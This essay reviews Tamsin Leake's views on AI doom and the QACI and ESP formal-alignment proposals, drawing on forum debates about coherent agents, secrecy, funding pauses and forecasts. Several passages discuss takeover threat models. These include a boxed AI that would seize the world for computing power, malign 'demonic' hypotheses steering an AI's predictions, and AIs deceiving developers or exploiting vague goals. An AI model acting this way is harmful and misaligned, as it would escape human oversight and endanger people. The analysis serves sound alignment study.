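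Leventov is right that worlds nobody can observe cannot show that an SGCA is easy to build, but Leake does not use them to argue this in the dialogue. The character says that the direct arguments about how such an AI would work still hold, and uses survival to explain why the absence of such an AI is "not much evidence for its difficulty". This is more cautious than the sentence Leventov attacked, which gives the deaths as the reason current AI is not agentic.

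The estimate depends on how much survival counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody thinks an SGCA is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that 90% of worlds would be dead by now if it were easy but only 10% if it were hard. Counting survival in full raises the probability that it is hard from 50% to 90%, while ignoring survival leaves it at 50%. Leake, who treats survival as real but weakened evidence, would get a probability somewhere in between. They said they were working on a post with "actual math", but they give no rule in their comment for choosing how much weight survival should get.

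The view predicts that nobody will live alongside a published, strong and unaligned agent with a coherent goal. One commenter thought ChaosGPT already contradicted this. Somebody had given the program the explicit goal of destroying humanity, but it did little except talk about nuclear weapons. It was too weak to count as a strong agent, as the commenter partly acknowledged. But Leake's defenders need to say in advance how strong an agent must be to count, because otherwise they could call any harmless agent too weak.

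### Whether powerful AI will be coherent

Other critics doubted that SGCAs were the thing to worry about. In *contra strong coherence*, a LessWrong writer who posts as Dragon God argues that nothing in nature chooses its actions by maximising one simple, unchanging utility function. Animals, people and trained networks instead follow habits that worked in the past, and different situations bring out different habits. Dragon God argues that such agents would not want to turn themselves into maximisers, because that would violate their existing preferences, and says they would themselves refuse a pill that had this effect.

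Leake replied that they expected both the AI that kills everyone and the AI that saves everyone to be SGCAs, but could imagine giving up only the first belief. AI without coherent goals might slowly take power from people over 20 to 40 years, but Leake thought that about five years in, somebody would find the "clever trick or two" needed to build an SGCA out of existing machine learning, and that everyone would then die quickly. They explained the absence of SGCAs in nature by saying that the shortest path from evolved life to a coherent agent is for a messy species like ours to build one.

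Dragon God replied that the possibility of such an agent does not show that anyone will build it, and that nobody knows how to design a competent one on purpose. Someone else pointed out that people can build things unlike themselves, and that a developer could put a capable mind inside a program that compares plans and picks the best. This seems to show that SGCAs are possible, but not that they will come first. Leake said they could not fully explain why they expected SGCAs, partly because the explanation could help somebody build one. That may be responsible, but it means outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

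Another participant accepted that strong optimisers would eventually control the future but drew a different conclusion from Leake's. This person argued that the first powerful AIs would be only weakly coherent and would build the strong optimisers, so humans could most usefully work on aligning the weakly coherent ones. The participant saw characters played by language models as the obvious candidates for these early AIs. If this is right, Leake could be correct about what eventually controls the future and still be working on the wrong problem.

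### Starting with something easier

One sympathetic reader wanted Orthogonal to try its methods on smaller problems first, such as making an AI correctable or having it maximise the amount of diamond in the world. The reader thought a good plan should let people scale it up gradually and should not depend on superintelligence to avoid a catastrophe.

Orthogonal's side replied to this objection that the group had recently changed QACI so that the person's answer scores the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds. A weaker system could then produce something modest but useful, such as a textbook from the future or readable advice on how to end the period of greatest danger. Orthogonal's side also rejected diamonds as a practice problem, arguing that defining "diamond" for an AI whose understanding of physics may change is harder than alignment, whereas QACI only has to pick out a piece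 of data and the person connected to it.

The change helps, because people can read advice before they follow it. But a weak system would be worse at guessing what a person would say after thinking for a very long time, so its advice might be poor in ways that are hard to notice.

The new version also needs a very strong box. In the dialogue, the AI returns a single action, such as one command for a computer to run, and its developers must block every other way it could affect the world. The AI cares only about finding a high-scoring output, and Leake writes that it would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for the task if it could. The reader who had asked for a dial worried that an AI under so many constraints would have to be strongly superintelligent to work at all, and nobody answered. Leake's own theory of change also suggests that the AI would need to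 be that capable, since it says the AI must eventually leave human control and improve itself beyond recognition to save the world. Leventov thought releasing it would be reckless, even if people trusted its design, unless they had first prepared the world's infrastructure and institutions for misaligned AI.

### Whether morality fits in a formula

Two commenters objected to the mathematical approach. One wrote that no equation specifies how a rescue robot should save a person from a burning house. The other said that their own morality relied on fuzzy recognition of features, which nobody could compress into simple mathematics. This commenter did not expect a formula to work for an AI if it could not guide their own decisions. Leake did not reply to either of them, or to Leventov, in the discussion.

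QACI's design partly addresses this. The mathematics points to a person instead of describing what is good, so the person is free to use fuzzy judgement. Their answer must be an expression that a computer could in principle evaluate, but it can call for further intervals in which they consider particular actions one by one.

Another objection concerns the choice of person rather than the formula. A commenter on QACI was 60% confident that nearly everyone, including Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud, would arrive at almost the same values if they were rational enough. That leaves a 40% chance that the choice matters a great deal, in which case a formal goal that worked perfectly would carry out the wishes of whoever happened to be at the computer.

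## What changed after 2023 and what did not

Leake's expectations changed little after they published the formal plan. In 2024 Leake still wrote that "we're gonna die of AI soon" and still wanted a goal made entirely of mathematics. Leake did change the practical advice they gave other people and the design of the mathematical goal.

Most of the later statements are forum comments, and many have no date. A copy of Leake's LessWrong profile from 25 November 2024 helps to put them in order. Leake's remarks about funding PauseAI and about the foolishness of lab leaders appear only in another copy of the profile, so they are probably later, but no exact date could be found. The last full post listed on the profile is from 2024, so there is little evidence of what Leake thought in 2025 and 2026.

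### Slowing AI down

In May 2023 Leake wrote that Orthogonal greatly favoured governance and coordination, but that there was too little time for these to achieve much beyond "buying a few years at most". Leake also worried that people and governments who learned about AI risk through publicity might simply find AI impressive and join the race.

A few extra years matter to a group that hoped to make significant progress within "months to years". If the group would otherwise have three years, a three-year delay could double its time.

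In an undated comment, Leake expressed hope of persuading the current heads of the major labs. That hope fits this view well, because persuading them requires only a few conversations and avoids the publicity that worried Leake in 2023. Leake was much less sure about spending money, and by November 2024 had written that the hard part of donating was finding anything that lowers the probability of doom rather than raising it.

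Leake later became more definite. People who expect AI to transform the economy sometimes buy shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train it. Leake advised giving the money instead to groups that try to slow AI down, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful systems. They thought this was better even for someone entirely selfish. Leake had argued in an earlier comment that money will be useless after superintelligence arrives, because people will either be dead or live in a utopia where their old wealth probably won't matter.

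One forum user made a case for investing before donating. They guessed that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could reduce expected spending on AI by $2.5 billion by contributing to a pause. If a further $50 million bought the same reduction, each donated dollar would prevent $50 of AI spending. If somebody invested $5 billion in Nvidia and half of it went into building more AI, donating an extra return of 1%, or $50 million, would be enough to cancel the harm.

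Leake replied that they stood by their advice even if the investor planned to donate later, but gave no calculation. One possible defence is based on their timelines. They once used a ten-year half-life as an illustration, which means that about 7% of worlds are lost each year, and a donation planned for next year never happens in those worlds. With the forum user's figures, the shares would then have to return about 8% a year for waiting to make sense. Nvidia's shares have often done better than that, so the defence isn't decisive. It would be stronger if early campaigning made later campaigning more effective.

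There is also a limit to how much money such groups can use. Leake thought $10 million would be a lot for them, but admitted that this was "not a very informed take". PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that funding the movement is among the best uses of money for anyone who wants to reduce AI risk. It says it knows of no other organisation building such a movement across continents. PauseAI would benefit from such funding.

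The advice looks more like a change of emphasis than a change of mind. Leake already wanted more time in 2023, and nothing in the later comments suggests that they expected a pause to replace alignment research. They compared PauseAI only with Nvidia, which is a low standard, and didn't say it was a better use of money than research. The one tension is over publicity, since a protest movement works by making people aware of AI risk. Leake may have decided that a campaign about danger attracts fewer people to the race than a product that shows how useful AI is, but they don't explain this in the comments.

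### Secrecy and the trouble with popular AI

Leake's views on secrecy stayed much the same. In 2023 they wrote that most methods for controlling what happens inside current AI systems were "net harmful when published". Leake later removed some of their posts from public listings because many people were concerned about carelessness with exfohazards (information that is dangerous to spread).

They gave their reasons most fully in the autumn of 2024, in a discussion of *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*. "Cyborg" tools are programs that help a person think and write together with a language model. The post argues for releasing them openly, on the grounds that alignment researchers mostly read and write while the people who make AI more powerful mostly write code. Good tools would also show the public what existing models can really do. The post expresses the gap in public understanding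 as

lag = model capability × (amplification from the best possible interface − amplification from the current interface)

On this account, poor software hides the danger from the people who might act on it.

Leake thought, with some uncertainty, that the effect would go the other way. As with frightening accidents, they expected the people who decide to build a powerful AI to do more harm than the people who become cautious do good. They argued that if the public knows less, a larger share of the people who understand AI's power will be those who thought hard about it themselves, whom they expected to be more reasonable than average. Leake therefore wanted alignment researchers to have better access to such tools than the general public, and thought wide access to AI assistants was harmful for the same reason. They didn't think it helped much if the assistants themselves were safe, writing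 in another comment that a harmless "superassistant" is "one query away from outputting world-ending code".

The tool's author replied that secrecy only postpones the shock, because everyone will eventually discover what AI can do and society will then face a power it had no chance to prepare for. Leake agreed that this was inevitable but thought that people could delay it and that somebody had to save the world first. The tool's author conceded that experiments with good tools can lead to unexpected advances, and gave the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. People discovered it by playing with language models, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it.

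The same reasoning explains Leake's anger at OpenAI. They criticized the company most for turning its GPT models into a heavily marketed product and causing a "giant public frenzy", and less for building them. They thought researchers would have had more time if OpenAI had kept the models to itself. In one comment they called the company "unambiguously evil" for this, and later explained that they meant pursuing short-term profit even though this noticeably raised the risk that everyone dies.

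Several people thought this was too strong. One said that releasing a product can be right if a less careful company is about to release something similar, although they didn't think this applied to OpenAI. Another recalled an argument by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that it is safer to develop powerful AI early because it will then improve more gradually. This person added that Altman's attempt to raise trillions of dollars for computing undercut the argument, since more chips would allow faster improvement. Someone else said interpretability had become much more practical now that researchers had capable models to study.

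The strongest argument against Leake is that popular products can make people more cautious. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), whose author had signed an open letter calling for a pause, judges OpenAI a good influence overall because its products were useful but visibly fallible, which let people discuss AI in concrete terms. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* looks forward to further public scares for a similar reason. It mentions the odd early behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat and warns that safety advocates could easily waste such opportunities.

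Events since then give some support to both sides. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the labs were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development while warning of catastrophe, which is close to the race that Leake feared. But Axios also found that the politics of AI were changing fast. Opposition had mostly concerned jobs, deepfakes, electricity bills and data centres until a researcher at Anthropic resigned and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". People who had never used an AI product might have paid less attention to the accusation. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its models private, so this evidence can't settle the argument.

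### Leaders who act against their own survival

Leake thinks lab leaders are endangering themselves along with everyone else, not sacrificing others for their own benefit. In the later comments, Leake says people usually expect the head of a large organisation to be either good or selfish, and rarely imagine "suicidal fools" who are half-knowingly trying to kill everyone, including themselves. Leake thinks this makes the risk hard to explain. Anyone who assumes companies follow their own interests will conclude that the danger can't be real, because dying is not in a company's interest.

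Leake's "vague best guess" about the cause is ordinary bad judgement. Someone who already works in AI has invested a lot in it and is tempted to find reasons why the work is safe, or to enjoy the money without thinking about it. Leake believes the same person, with a clear head, would see that a few years of wealth are not worth a higher chance of dying soon.

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers some support. It describes inventors who harmed themselves, such as Thomas Midgley, who got lead poisoning from the leaded petrol he insisted was safe. But it says AI is more complicated, because many lab executives openly acknowledge the danger and say they have reconciled themselves to it. Axios also reports that when the Anthropic researcher resigned, the head of alignment science there agreed that AI could kill humanity but stayed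 at the company.

Self-deception doesn't explain these people very well. They may believe that someone worse would take their place, or that AI could save them and their families from illness and death. One commenter on Leake's attack on OpenAI made the second point, arguing that most people are not utilitarians and may reasonably accept some risk to humanity's distant future for a chance to avoid dying. Another replied that even a purely selfish person should want to stop if alignment is very hard. The two then largely agreed that how hard people think alignment is matters more here than their ethics.

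Leake has also tried to show that rational rivals could slow down. In a post marked "I think this is right?", Leake imagines two chief executives, Alice of ArmaggAI and Bob of BigModelsAI. Each wants to be the first to build a superintelligence aligned to their own "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what someone would want if they knew more and thought longer. In this scenario, the winner's AI will take over the universe.

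An example with invented numbers shows why the two leaders race and how they might stop. Suppose an AI built in a hurry has a 20% chance of being aligned, and one built slowly has a 30% chance. If both leaders choose the same speed, each wins half the time. If only one races, that leader wins 80% of the time. The table gives each leader's expected share of the future if the winner keeps everything and if the winner gives half to the loser.

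| What they do | Winner keeps everything | Winner gives half away |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 15% each | 15% each |
| Alice goes slowly, Bob races | Alice 6%, Bob 16% | 11% each |
| Both race | 10% each | 10% each |

If the winner keeps everything, Alice and Bob each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So they both race and get 10%, although they could have had 15%. If the winner shares, each does better by going slowly, because all that matters is whether *somebody* builds an aligned AI.

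A winner who already controls the universe has no ordinary reason to give half of it away. To explain why the winner would still do so, Leake relies on logical decision theory (LDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what others will predict about it. An agent that would break the bargain would never have been offered it, so an LDT agent keeps its word. Leake calls such an agreement an "LDT handshake" and has used the same idea to argue that people can expect more from aligned superintelligences if they don't help OpenAI make survival less likely.

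The argument works only if Alice and Bob can predict each other well and want things that can be divided. Real executives may have little reason to trust an AI that their rival hasn't built yet. The argument also gives people no reason to slow down if they think their own AI is almost certain to be aligned. If Leake is right about self-deception, many of the people it is meant to persuade think this.

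### From QACI to ESP

The main technical change was a new attempt at the mathematical goal. Leake first worked on a second version of QACI, which would find the user by looking for whatever is interacting with the AI's computer and would no longer need a long random string. They later came to think that another idea, the "epistemic state prior" (ESP), superseded this version.

ESP is meant to solve a problem with how QACI makes guesses. The AI weighs many hypotheses about the person's answer, and Leake insists that it should not act only on the most likely one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the person would score action A at 10 and action B at 9, and a 40% chance that they would score A at −100 and B at 8. An AI that acts on the more likely hypothesis chooses A, whereas an AI that weights both by their probability gets an average score of −34 for A and 8.6 for B, and chooses B.

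This makes the result depend heavily on the prior, the weight each hypothesis gets before the AI has seen any evidence. QACI favours simpler universes, much like Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. Such a prior may be malign, because a short program could describe a universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and those beings might realise that someone is using their universe to make predictions. They could arrange for the predictions to be right for a long time and then wrong when an error would benefit them. In QACI, the AI might then act on these beings' wishes as if they were the person's answer.

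In *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* (2024), Leake calls hypotheses of this kind "demonic". One possible defence is for the AI to choose the action with the best worst case across all the hypotheses it can't rule out. But Leake suspects that any reasonable action will be disastrous under some hypothesis, so the AI might never do anything.

Leake's own proposal starts from the idea that the prior only needs to contain some hypothesis that hands control back to the real user, rather than a perfect model of the user, as long as that hypothesis gets enough weight before a demonic one can do any damage. Leake therefore wants to replace guesses about which program produces the user's behaviour with guesses about what the user believes.

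In ESP, the AI assigns a probability to the user's belief in each statement at each moment. It treats statements as written expressions, because a person can be sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and unsure about a long calculation that also comes to 4. The beliefs should be fairly consistent but not perfectly so, since a perfectly consistent person would already know every mathematical truth. The prior also includes estimates of how much information the user's beliefs contain in total and how much they change each second. The user then makes explicit claims, including some about their own likely behaviour, and the AI uses these to infer the user's other beliefs.

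Leake applies this to a chatbot that lets a user talk to a version of their past self who has had a very long time to think. Every second, the chatbot prints its prediction of what that self would add to the conversation. The past self has the most influence over the result, so an AI would gain less by manipulating the user during the conversation.

Leake admits that ESP is a sketch. They call the mathematics "mostly pseudomath" and say they are writing the post only "because apparently nobody else will". They also point out that ESP might bring back the original problem, because an AI that has to consider many possible rules of inference and favour the simple ones may in effect be weighing short programs again. One reader asked whether the prior would collapse if the user made a fundamental mistake that was hard to notice. The question matters because ESP relies on the user's claims to keep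 out the demonic hypotheses, but Leake replied only to another part of the comment.

Like QACI, ESP can express the CEV of only one person or a small group. Leake thinks this is enough because someone who wants all of humanity to get what it values will make that the goal, and can also use their unlimited thinking time to design a better process and defer to it. Leake sees the remaining problem as finding someone "smart and reasonable" whose values would survive the process, and thought a few people at MIRI might qualify. Finding such a person is probably easier than writing down human values, but choosing the wrong one would still be a permanent mistake.

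Someone suggested describing QACI to an AI in plain English and letting it find the matching concept. Leake feared that a superintelligence would use any vagueness to choose whichever values made its job easiest. They accepted that weaker AIs might help write a formal version, but thought people had "barely tried" to do it by hand.

### Forecasts and evidence by late 2026

Leake's expectation of doom before 2040 no longer looks unusually early compared with forecasts of powerful AI. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. That month, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before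 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Even Erdil's short-term figure is higher than the chance of doom between late 2026 and the start of 2029 on the illustrative ten-year half-life, which is about 14%. But doom is a different event from those Erdil and Legg forecast. Legg's minimal AGI might be no more capable than an ordinary person, and an intelligence explosion leads to doom only if the resulting AI has the wrong goals and nobody can stop it. The forecasts therefore support Leake's view of how soon very powerful AI could exist, but not of what it will do.

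Leake's closest ally on that question among people who work with current models may be Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also places the main difficulties ahead. In *AI is easy to control*, the optimists Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue instead that developers' success in training models on human feedback is good evidence that they can control AI, and put the risk of catastrophe at around 1%. One commenter on Leake's attack on OpenAI disagreed with this essay but thought that reasonable people could hold its view and that safety advocates should take it seriously.

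Leake's general reason for discounting this evidence is that current AIs "are not representative of what dealing with powerful optimizers is like". Once powerful optimisers exist, they said, nobody will have time to study them, because "they'll just quickly eat us". If so, a chatbot's good behaviour is little evidence of how an AI that could take over the world would behave. The chatbot may behave well because its goals are good, or because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly.

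How much the good behaviour of today's models should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely they thought it was if alignment is easy than if it is hard. Suppose someone is 80% sure that alignment is hard, and expects models like today's to behave well with 90% probability if it is easy. If they expect good behaviour with 80% probability if alignment is hard, seeing it lowers their confidence that alignment is hard only to 78%. If they expect it with 30% probability, their confidence falls to 57%. Leake thinks good behaviour is almost as likely if alignment is hard, while the optimists think people should consider it much less likely in that case.

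The same reasoning limits what Leake's supporters can claim. If current models are a poor guide to powerful ones, then cheating and deception by current models are also weaker evidence that alignment is hard. Failures in weak systems are still somewhat more informative than successes, because developers who can't give a weak system the right goals will probably struggle with a strong one, while methods that work on a weak system could fail later. But many failures in weak systems come from incompetence, which might diminish as systems become more capable.

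Leake's argument also weakens as AI systems become more like the ones Leake fears. Leake was writing about models that mostly answered questions, but developers now use models as agents that carry out long tasks. Good behaviour is better evidence when it comes from an agent that could gain something by deceiving its developers than from a chatbot that never had the chance. Leake could reply that even this agent can't yet overpower humanity, and that its behaviour might change once it can. No test on a weaker system could completely rule that out.
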